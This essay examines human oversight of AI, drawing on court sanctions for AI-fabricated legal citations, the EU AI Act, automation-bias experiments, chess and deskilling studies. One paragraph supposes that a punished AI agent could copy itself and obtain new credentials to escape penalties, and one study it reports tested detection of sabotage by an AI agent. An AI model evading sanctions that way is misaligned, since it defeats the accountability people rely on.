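Courts are punishing more lawyers for relying on AI. Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of decisions in which courts dealt with AI-invented material, mostly fake citations. By October 2026 it listed 2,184 decisions, about two-thirds of them American. Vaquill counted the American entries that involved lawyers and found 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 so far. Of these lawyer entries, 116 record a professional sanction. Where an entry gives a sum, the median is $3,000 and the highest is about $110,000.

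Some courts have suspended lawyers, a much harsher penalty than a fine. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months. In November Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a lawyer who had been dishonest about four invented cases, though she had also neglected clients, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). New Mexico's highest court instead fined a lawyer over police testimony that ChatGPT had invented in a murder appeal, as The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports. Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) describes a Canadian costs order that an expert called the country's highest of this kind.

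These lawyers had far more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, because anyone with access to a legal database can look up a case in minutes. Courts may also consider how much control each lawyer had. A Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, who said he had received the filing at the last minute, took responsibility anyway, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

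A lawyer answers for the AI tool's errors as well as her own carelessness. UNC Law Library cites research finding that specialised legal research tools hallucinate at rates of 17 to 33 per cent. Vaquill counts roughly 30 to 40 of the American lawyer entries that name a product sold to lawyers.

Small fines give lawyers little reason to check citations. Suppose checking a filing's citations takes a lawyer two hours, which she values at $600. If the only penalty is a $3,000 fine, checking is worthwhile only when skipping it carries more than a 20 per cent chance of being fined. If she would instead be suspended and lose $100,000 in income, the chance need only exceed 0.6 per cent. The rising number of fake-citation cases doesn't prove that penalties have failed, since lawyers also use AI more, and nobody knows how many fake citations courts have missed.

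The cases show strong demand for verification that needs diligence more than legal expertise, such as confirming that a cited case exists, which a paralegal can do. A lawyer has to judge whether the case supports the argument, but a court is much less likely to punish a lawyer for getting that wrong.

### Laws that require human oversight

Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that human review is becoming the default safeguard for AI in American government. But Green (2021) reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments, and his findings give reasons to distrust this safeguard. Some of the policies restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some emphasise that officials may override the algorithm, and others demand "meaningful" human involvement. Green found that people mostly cannot do what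 these policies require, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. An agency can also get around a ban on "solely" automated decisions by hiring a clerk to approve every one.

Green argues that such policies make matters worse by giving officials false confidence in flawed algorithms and letting agencies and vendors shift blame to frontline staff. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan before the agency could go ahead. Under his proposal, governments would probably need fewer people to approve individual decisions and more experts who can test a system in advance.

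*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that make high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Before anyone acts on a match from a remote biometric system, such as facial recognition, at least two competent people must confirm it separately. EU or national law can waive this check for police, migration and border work.

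None of these duties applies yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to make human oversight of high-risk systems possible, and Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to competent people. Neither article limits how many decisions one person may oversee or sets the share of errors that person must catch. A company might therefore comply by appointing a few capable overseers, each responsible for a very large number of decisions.

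Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) summarises Melanie Fink's analysis of the article. Fink, who teaches European law there, judges whether oversight can be effective by the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. In practice, the conditions for effective oversight are often missing. TechDispatch (2025), a European data-protection report, says people often wrongly assume that operators have the authority to decide and suitable means of overriding the system. Fink warns that civil servants may be formally accountable for decisions that they have neither the time nor the understanding to influence. She thinks people are not very good at checking an algorithm's accuracy but can give those affected a hearing. She wants lawmakers to decide what the human is there to do and to choose tasks that people do well.

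### Deterrence and appeal

A person who answers for the work can be valuable even if she catches few errors. For example, a hospital director who would lose her job over a preventable death might test AI systems carefully before buying one. If the tests lead her to choose a system that errs in 0.5 per cent of cases instead of 1 per cent, she saves $150 a case at the claim rates used above. This is as much as the careful reviewer saved, and she does it without reading any cases.

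Such threats work on people because a person cannot easily take on a new identity. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that a punished AI agent could copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as the owners of a failed company can start another to escape its debts. Elish also thinks it reasonable to hold humans accountable, since machines cannot answer to society in a way that serves justice. But she objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error and not the designer's.

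*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that holding a human liable for harm that nobody could practicably have prevented deters nothing and may be unfair. It proposes placing AI agents inside companies whose owners could lose up to the value of their stake. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggests that agents could have registered capital or insurance to cover the damage they do. Either arrangement could compensate victims without an expert's signature. Where deterrence still requires holding a person liable, it should be someone with power over the system, who is more likely to be a director than the professional who signs the output.

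A person can also hear appeals. When an algorithm refuses someone a benefit, they may want an official who will listen and can change the decision. Suppose an agency makes 900,000 decisions a year, 2 per cent of applicants appeal, and each appeal takes two hours. If each official works 1,500 hours a year, the agency needs 24 of them to hear appeals. That is far fewer than the hundred needed to review every decision carefully, but more than the ten needed to review every decision hurriedly.

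Demand for people to hear appeals need not disappear as AI improves, because people also contest correct decisions. Hearing an appeal well takes knowledge of the rules and skill in dealing with people. An experienced caseworker may have both, but an analyst who excelled at scoring applications may not.

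## When human review improves AI output and when it worsens it

Reviewers remove errors, but they also add some by overturning right answers, a possibility the liability examples left out. The better the AI is, the more right answers there are to overturn.

For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, suppose the AI is wrong in a share e of cases. A reviewer corrects a share c of its errors and wrongly overturns a share f of its right answers. Her review raises accuracy only if

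e × c > (1 − e) × f

An AI that is wrong 5 per cent of the time makes 500 errors in 10,000 cases. A reviewer who corrects 60 per cent of them adds 300 right answers. She cancels that gain if she also overturns 300, or 3.2 per cent, of the 9,500 answers that were already right. The table shows the same calculation for other error rates.

| AI's error rate | Errors she corrects in 10,000 cases | Share of right answers she can overturn before review lowers accuracy |
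|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,200 | 15% |
| 5% | 300 | 3.2% |
| 1% | 60 | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 6 | 0.06% |

A reviewer who improves one AI system's output can therefore worsen the output of its successor. As the AI gets better, she has to be more careful about overruling it, but she adds nothing if she never does.

Accuracy can be the wrong goal when some errors do more harm than others. Suppose a missed tumour does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, and the reviewer catches missed tumours but also raises extra false alarms. If the AI's error rate is 1 per cent, she could overturn about 6 per cent of its right answers before doing more harm than good.

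### Teams compared with their stronger member

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the teams outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but trailed whichever did better alone, people or AI, by 0.23. A difference of 0.2 is usually called small and 0.5 medium. An employer who knew whether people or AI did better at a task would, on average, have got better results by using only that one.

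The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the team outperformed either alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

One group of researchers found that human review improved an AI's output in one task and worsened it in another, although the AI was 73 per cent accurate at both and the screen layout and pool of participants were the same. At classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. At spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. If so, experts should make the best reviewers, but only while they are still better than the AI at the task.

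The type of work mattered too. Teaming up reduced performance when the task was to choose between fixed options. It appeared to improve performance when the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, but there were only 34 such results and the improvement could have been due to chance.

Most of these experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and few used generative AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect, which might have meant that the losses were fading.

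*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find recent experiments with generative AI and extract their results. Across 420 papers, teams of people and AI beat people alone by an effect size of 0.53. In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, teams did worse than whichever was better, the person or the AI, by 0.35. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some of the extracted figures may be wrong. They also excluded work that had not been peer reviewed, so the models in the experiments are older than those in use at the end of 2026.

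### Following wrong advice

A team can do worse than its AI would alone if people accept the AI's wrong answers, which is called automation bias, or reject its right ones.

The best-known test of automation bias among doctors is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product but which the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table uses the accuracy rates in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning. The last column shows the overall accuracy those rates imply when 30 per cent of suggestions are wrong, as in those 40 cases.

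| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Implied overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Accepting every suggestion would have given 70 per cent. Only the very experienced radiologists did better than that, and by a single point. They corrected nearly half of the errors, but they also departed from about 18 per cent of the right suggestions. With an AI that was wrong 5 per cent of the time, the same habits would have dragged accuracy down from 95 to about 80 per cent. (Some of these departures may have been to a neighbouring point on the scale, with little effect on the patient.)

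*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 successor to the mammography study, also found that experience protected readers from AI errors. Nine readers looked for bulging arteries in 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 63 per cent unremarkable when they worked alone, but only 23 per cent when they saw the AI's finding. Very experienced readers called 63 per cent unremarkable both times. With so few readers, this is weak evidence that AI errors don't affect experts, but it is consistent with the mammography study's finding that experts are harder to mislead.

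A reviewer who changes their mind after seeing the AI's output may be correcting an oversight rather than showing bias. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists said they changed ratings about as often because the AI helped them see something they had missed as because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence in a rating, the main reason was trust in the AI. A hospital that counted only changed ratings would miss these changes in confidence.

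### Whether a better AI makes a worse partner

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua, argues that a more accurate AI can lead to worse decisions because people stop checking it. Suppose a recruiter always finds the right answer when she checks, but thinks checking is worth the effort only if the AI has more than a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. She will check an AI that is 85 per cent accurate and correct all its mistakes, but if it is 95 per cent accurate she will accept its answers unchecked and get 5 per cent of her decisions wrong.

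To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. They had to pick candidates whose mathematical ability was above a certain level, and he knew the candidates' real scores from an international test of adult skills. Some recruiters had no AI. The others had an AI that was 75, 85 or 100 per cent accurate, and he told them roughly how accurate it was.

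The result is weaker evidence that good AI makes people careless than is often claimed. Recruiters made the right decision about 72 per cent of the time without AI, 75 per cent with the worse AI and 74 per cent with the better one. The difference between the two AI groups could easily be chance. Recruiters with the worse AI came out ahead only on a ten-point score that also counted their confidence, and only barely. Recruiters with the better AI did not slack off compared with those who had none. Both groups spent about 20 seconds on each application, while those with the worse AI spent about 30.

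Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws attention to a larger effect. The better AI was right 85 per cent of the time on its own, and recruiters who used it were about 11 points less accurate. Dell'Acqua's figures show that they followed its advice in about 74 per cent of cases. Together, these numbers imply that in 1,000 applications they corrected roughly 78 of its 150 errors and overturned roughly 184 of its 850 right answers. Correcting half the errors is respectable, but they overturned about 22 per cent of the right answers, and that share needed to be below 9 per cent for their review to improve accuracy. They intervened too often, and Collins would take recruiters out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

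He also doubts that the effect of AI quality would replicate. The recruiters read that the better tool had performed "very well" and the worse one "well", among other differences in wording, so nobody can tell whether they reacted to the accuracy figures or the wording. If the wording was responsible, an employer could keep the better AI and describe it more modestly.

Experience did not help recruiters the way it helped radiologists. Experienced recruiters did better than novices with the worse AI, but they gained less than novices from the AI that was always right, because they were more inclined to rely on their own judgment. Confidence can help experts catch an AI's mistakes, but it can also lead them to overrule the AI when it is right.

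### Discounting right advice

Physicians have also failed to use much of an AI's accuracy. Margondai and colleagues cite an experiment by Goh and colleagues (2024) in which physicians diagnosed cases with or without GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's leading models. The physicians' median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

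Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, looked more closely at how such losses arise. They first circulated the study in 2023 and used an AI from 2019. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to diagnose chest X-rays and varied whether each saw the AI's estimate, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. They measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five chest specialists.

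The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its estimates, they moved their own about 18 per cent closer to the AI's, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve their accuracy, bringing their estimates 4 per cent closer to the specialists'. The radiologists therefore had something to add, as supporters of the human-in-the-loop model would expect, although an AI that could also read the history would narrow that advantage.

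On average, the gains and losses from AI assistance cancelled out. The AI helped when it was confident that a disease was absent and did harm when it was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The first was that radiologists gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of its proper weight on a logarithmic scale, so evidence that should have multiplied the odds of disease by ten multiplied them by less than two. On its own, this mistake would only have wasted some of the benefit.

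The damage came from the second mistake, which was to treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence although it was based on the same X-ray. Suppose that one patient in ten has a disease, and a faint shadow leads both the radiologist and the AI to put one patient's risk at 30 per cent. If the radiologist then raises her estimate because the AI's is well above average, she counts the same shadow twice.

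About half of the radiologists improved with AI. Agarwal and colleagues report that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicts who will improve, but they cite a 2026 study by Martin in which radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically improved more. An employer who chooses reviewers by seniority may therefore be selecting for the wrong quality.

### Where people added value in 2026

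In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (May 2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested whether people and AI complement each other across much more varied work. They collected 1,886 questions on general knowledge, science, long documents, facts that require a web search, and detecting deception. They dropped 300 factual questions from the main analysis because the AI got almost all of them right.

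GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence, and the researchers used its most common answer. Three to five people, from a group of more than 420 recruited online, also answered each question. The researchers used 40 per cent of the questions to learn how far to trust each side's confidence, then used the other 952 to test several rules for choosing between the model's answer and the people's. The table shows one of the two most successful rules, which took the majority answer among the people when they were confident and the model was not.

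| Type of question | People | AI | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that require a web search | 69.4% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| Long documents | 61.1% | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| Graduate-level science | 44.3% | 68.2% | 69.3% |
| Conversations with a hidden agenda | 83.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| Sabotage by an AI agent | 42.2% | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| All 952 questions, including other types | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |

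The overall gain of 0.4 points amounts to four questions, and the study was far too small to distinguish that from luck. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 per cent of questions. Someone who always knew whom to believe could have reached about 78 per cent, so the rule captured less than a twentieth of the possible gain. This was because the model was often just as confident when it was wrong. On questions about deception, its confidence was no better than chance at showing which answers to doubt.

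People outscored the AI on only one type of question, conversations with a hidden agenda, and by a single question out of 60. But people picked up signs of manipulation that resembled everyday fraud, while the AI was better at spotting technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine operations. People were also good at simple facts they could look up directly. On the 20 search questions where the AI was least confident, they scored 45 per cent and the AI scored 30 per cent.

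Xu and colleagues then tried helping people with the questions the AI was least sure about. When people saw the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, the average person's accuracy rose from 28 to 38 per cent, about level with the AI. Accuracy rose by 17 percentage points where the AI's own answer was right, but by only 5 where it was wrong. The smaller gain could be due to chance. People had mostly learned to agree with the AI, which made them more accurate but no more useful for checking its answers.

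The researchers also had the AI split each question into smaller ones and passed the ones it was unsure of to people. This helped with web searches and long documents but failed completely at detecting deception. Given a suspicious conversation about gardening, the AI produced sub-questions about gardening and none about whether the other party was behaving suspiciously, so people's answers didn't address the deception.

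These people were not experts, and a physicist would presumably have beaten them at graduate-level science. GPT-5-mini was also far from the best model of 2026. The study is therefore weak evidence of how much a specialist could add today, but a firm that employs specialists would still have to work out which cases to send them.

### How long human-computer teams lasted in chess

Chess shows what can happen to teams of humans and computers as the computers improve. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, he promoted a form of chess in which each player consults a computer. In 1998 he drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov under these rules, a month after beating him 4–0 in ordinary rapid games. Both players now had a computer to calculate tactics, so Kasparov's greater skill at calculating them no longer gave him an advantage.

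For some years, people working with chess computers could still beat computers alone. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and machines, against a field that included grandmasters with computers. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill at directing the machines' analysis. Human input was still valuable, but it no longer came from the best chess players.

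It is hard to say when human players stopped improving on the play of chess programs. In a widely quoted count from a 2014 freestyle chess event, human-computer teams had 53 wins and computers alone had 42. This count proves little unless we know how many of each took part and what hardware they used. A long match between a strong team and the team's own program playing alone would be a better test, but there is little public evidence of that kind.

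In correspondence chess, players may consult programs and have days to think about a move, and nearly all top-level games now end in draws. If some players could still improve much on the programs' moves, they should win more often. The draws suggest at most that the human contribution had probably become very small by the late 2010s, since they would also be expected if perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

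Human review improves AI output only when the reviewer corrects more mistakes than they introduce. This explains why the advantage chess players had as partners to chess programs shrank as the programs improved. If a program chooses a bad move once in a thousand, it makes ten mistakes in 10,000 moves. A partner who corrects 60 per cent of them fixes six, and makes the play worse overall if they spoil more than six good moves. Other professions may keep their advantage for longer than the decade or two that chess players did, because chess has fixed rules and a clear result. Professional chess has survived anyway, because audiences want to watch people play.

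### Designs that help

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's estimate. Suppose an AI is right in 99 per cent of the 800 cases where it is confident and 75 per cent of the 200 where it is not, while a radiologist working alone is right in 85 per cent of both groups. The AI would get 942 of the 1,000 cases right and the radiologist 850. If the AI decided the 800 confident cases and the radiologist decided the other 200, they would get 962 right.

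Dividing the cases improves accuracy, but she then reads a fifth as many. The improvement also depends on how well the AI's confidence predicts whether it is right. If the 200 cases she receives are no harder for the AI than the rest, the total number of correct readings falls to about 924, which is worse than leaving every case to the AI. A large Swedish trial of breast screening used a related design, in which AI helped determine how many radiologists should read each scan.

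Experiments give some support to dividing work between people and AI. In the 2026 synthesis by Vaccaro and colleagues, teams did better when each handled different parts of a task. But the experiments differed in many other ways, so the division of labour may not have caused the improvement. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that many more cases should go to radiologists working with AI if radiologists could learn to combine the AI's evidence with their own correctly.

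Another design asks people for their own answer before they see the AI's. This keeps the human opinion independent, so the firm can learn something from a disagreement. Xu and colleagues found that combining the AI with people who had not seen its suggestions worked as well as combining it with people who had. But answering first doesn't teach people how much weight to give the AI's answer. Agarwal and colleagues measured double counting in radiologists who had also diagnosed the same patients without AI, some of them just beforehand. Asking first also takes as much expert time as working without AI, so a firm may want to do it only for a sample of cases or where mistakes would be very serious.

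A firm can test whether its reviewers help by planting known errors in the output they review and counting how many they catch, as Margondai and colleagues recommend. This measures c but probably overestimates it, because errors invented for a test may be easier to spot than a good model's real ones, and reviewers who often find errors are likely to stay more alert than those who rarely do.

The firm also has to measure f by including work it knows is right, and this is the harder part when the AI is good. If the AI's error rate is 1 per cent, a reviewer who catches 60 per cent of the errors can overturn only about six right answers in a thousand before she does more harm than good. If she overturns exactly six in a test of a thousand right answers, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.3 per cent, so the firm still wouldn't know whether she was making the work better or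 worse. It would need to test her on many thousands of cases.

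## Whether people lose skills when they supervise machines

A reviewer who passes such a test this year may fail it in five years, because checking a machine's work gives her less practice at doing the work herself. Bainbridge, writing about industrial plants and aircraft in 1983, described this as one of the "ironies of automation".

She argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator. Much of what remains is dealing with rare problems, which takes more skill than normal running because the operator has to work out what has happened and act before it gets worse. Operators used to keep up that skill by running the plant by hand every day, but the machine now runs it. The rest of the time they watch the machine, and experiments on watchkeeping had found that even a motivated person cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a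 display where hardly anything happens.

Bainbridge also saw that the loss of skill could take a generation to appear. The first people to supervise an automated plant learned their skills by running it manually, but their successors will not have had that experience. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice.

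### What airline pilots kept and what they lost

Airline pilots are a good test of the argument because they learn to fly by hand and then spend most of their careers supervising automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and switched off parts of the automation. The pilots had flown an average of nearly 18,000 hours.

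The pilots' hand-flying held up well. Only two said they practised at least sometimes with both the autopilot and the flight director off (the flight director is a display that tells the pilot which control movements to make). Yet when they flew an arrival without either, they left their assigned course in only one of 48 attempts. They strayed from their assigned speed in seven attempts and from their altitude in five. When the autopilot was flying, the figures were four and one, and these differences could be due to chance. They had more trouble keeping to the right speed when they had to abandon a landing and climb away.

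Navigation was much worse. The pilots had to navigate by radio beacon without the flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and sets up each leg of the route. All 16 had learned to do this, but none still practised it. Fifteen could tune in a beacon, so they had not forgotten how to work the equipment. But seven were off by two nautical miles or more when judging where they had to give up the landing. Six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the published minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without a significant error.

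The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings that normally announce a failure. In all but one case the pilot remarked that something was wrong, but many did not find out what. When an altimeter gave false readings, five pilots never checked the other altimeters, and all five left their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 flew on until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off at least four times. (That was a harsh test, since no instrument in the cockpit showed the right speed.)

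Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so nobody knows how well they would have done before they used automation. The contrast between the two kinds of skill is more convincing, because it appeared within the same pilots and because a 1971 experiment had found something similar. After four months without flying, pilots in that experiment had kept their hand-eye skills but were significantly worse at remembering procedures, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising abnormal situations.

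Most expert office work depends on the kind of skill the pilots lost. An engineer who approves AI-written maintenance reports has to know each machine's state and what should happen next, and has to find the cause of odd readings. If her skills fade as the pilots' did, she will still notice that a report is wrong but will be less able to say why, which makes her review less useful to her employer.

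People can stay engaged in a task while supervising a machine that does it. The pilots could have followed the computer's navigation closely and checked it against their charts, as airlines expect. Those whose minds wandered more during the simulation made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in errors. Inattention may have eroded their skill over the years, but pilots who found navigation difficult could also have been more prone to mind-wandering.

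### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that AI has made experts worse comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that, at the end of 2021, introduced an AI tool that marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen.

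After the tool arrived, the centres switched it on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared the colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 procedures after the change so the doctors had time to get used to the tool. The 19 doctors had nearly 28 years' experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

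| Procedures without AI | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Number of procedures | 795 | 648 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas found per procedure | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas found per procedure | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Procedures in which the doctor found cancer | 6 | 8 |
| Patients' median age | 62 | 59 |
| Share of patients who were women | 62% | 55% |

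The detection rate fell by six percentage points, so the doctors found an adenoma in about one fewer patient in every 17. With samples of this size, the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary on the study, the gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) doubts that the two groups of patients were comparable. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a decline, but the groups may have differed in other ways. It is also unclear whether the later patients who had a procedure without AI were selected at random. *Augmentation or erosion?* mentions seasonal variation and longer-term trends as other possible explanations for the decline.

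Zhou also points out that the study did not report withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera out. If the doctors hurried on days without AI, they would have found fewer adenomas without having lost any skill at recognising them. Doctors with decades of experience seem more likely to have changed their habits in three months than to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like.

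The other outcomes are less worrying. The fall in the number of adenomas per procedure could be due to chance, and the doctors found as many advanced adenomas and cancers as before. Any additional growths they missed were probably mostly small.

According to Healthcare in Europe, doctors' adenoma detection rate was 25.3 per cent in procedures with AI, lower than the 28.4 per cent before they had the tool. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, and it would also appear if the later patients had fewer adenomas. It is also possible that the doctors' skill declined so much that AI could not make up for it.

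Shazia Siddique, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, says in UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy* that the best performers declined the most. That is weak evidence that AI harms top performers in particular. Doctors averaged only about 76 procedures each across both periods, so some of the best early results were probably luck, and those doctors would have tended to do worse in the second period anyway.

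### Later studies of colonoscopy

A Norwegian trial found neither lasting learning nor deskilling among doctors who used AI for colonoscopies and then stopped. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors before, during and after their use of AI. The researchers counted the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres. Among experienced doctors, it was 28.3 per cent before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. Among less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI and was 36.3 per cent afterwards. The lasting part of that gain disappeared once the researchers allowed for which doctors had done the procedures. The three in this group who had found the fewest polyps at the start did very few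 colonoscopies in the last phase, which pushed up the group's figure.

This result is reassuring but doesn't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall to about 23 per cent, which would be almost as large as the fall in Poland. The Norwegian measure also excludes the smallest polyps, which the Polish doctors may have been missing.

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at a single centre for three years. The centre had AI in half its examination rooms, so doctors kept working both with and without it. A letter about the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), reports that the doctors' detection rates without AI continued to improve, especially among high performers. If regular use of AI quickly eroded the skill, their unaided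 results should have got worse.

The letter raises a different worry, that the tool may distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. Doctors found more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer in the rooms without AI. But cancers are usually easier to see than small polyps, as Siddique notes, so a gap that wide may be partly due to differences between the patients in the two groups, even though the groups appeared well matched.

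In the largest recent trial, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026) gave AI devices to randomly selected hospitals run by the US Veterans Health Administration. Across more than 334,000 colonoscopies, adenoma detection rates rose by four percentage points at hospitals with the devices and fell slightly at the others, according to AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. The trial measured results with the devices available, so it can't show how well those doctors would perform if they lost them. But it suggests that any loss of skill was too small to cancel the devices' benefit while doctors had them.

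Together, these studies indicate that a rapid, general loss of skill among experienced endoscopists is unlikely. They provide much less evidence about doctors who use AI for most of their careers or learn with it from the start.

### People who learn with AI

The pilots and endoscopists had learned their skills before they handed work to a machine. Most experiments with language models instead test whether people learn a skill in the first place. Failing to learn a skill is different from losing one, but it would leave a profession just as short of people who can check the machine.

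In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a Python library they had never used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. All then took a quiz without AI, and those who had used the assistant scored 17 per cent lower. They also hadn't finished the tasks significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant.

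The largest gap was in debugging (finding and fixing errors), the skill programmers need most when they supervise an AI. Those without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves, so they learned how. Shen and Tamkin then watched recordings of the sessions and grouped the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
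|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

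The groups were very small, and people chose their own way of working, so some groups may have scored higher partly because they had better learners. Still, the people who relied on the assistant to fix their code were the slowest and scored lowest on the quiz.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite overall. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it, and let only some of them use AI. On a short test without AI immediately afterwards, the students who had been allowed to use AI averaged 63 per cent and the others 56 per cent, a difference of 0.27 standard deviations. About three-quarters of the gap remained a week later.

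Part of the immediate gain may have come from cheating, which was more common in the AI group on the first test. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating explains at most about a third of the gain. The gains were smallest among the weakest students, so AI may have widened the gap between them and the rest.

Other experiments have found both losses and gains. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes trials by Liu and colleagues with a total of 1,222 participants. AI improved participants' results while they had it but lowered their later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among those who had asked for solutions rather than hints. However, when Contractor and Reyes compared their own result with 22 other estimates from randomised experiments, the average was a gain of 0.18.

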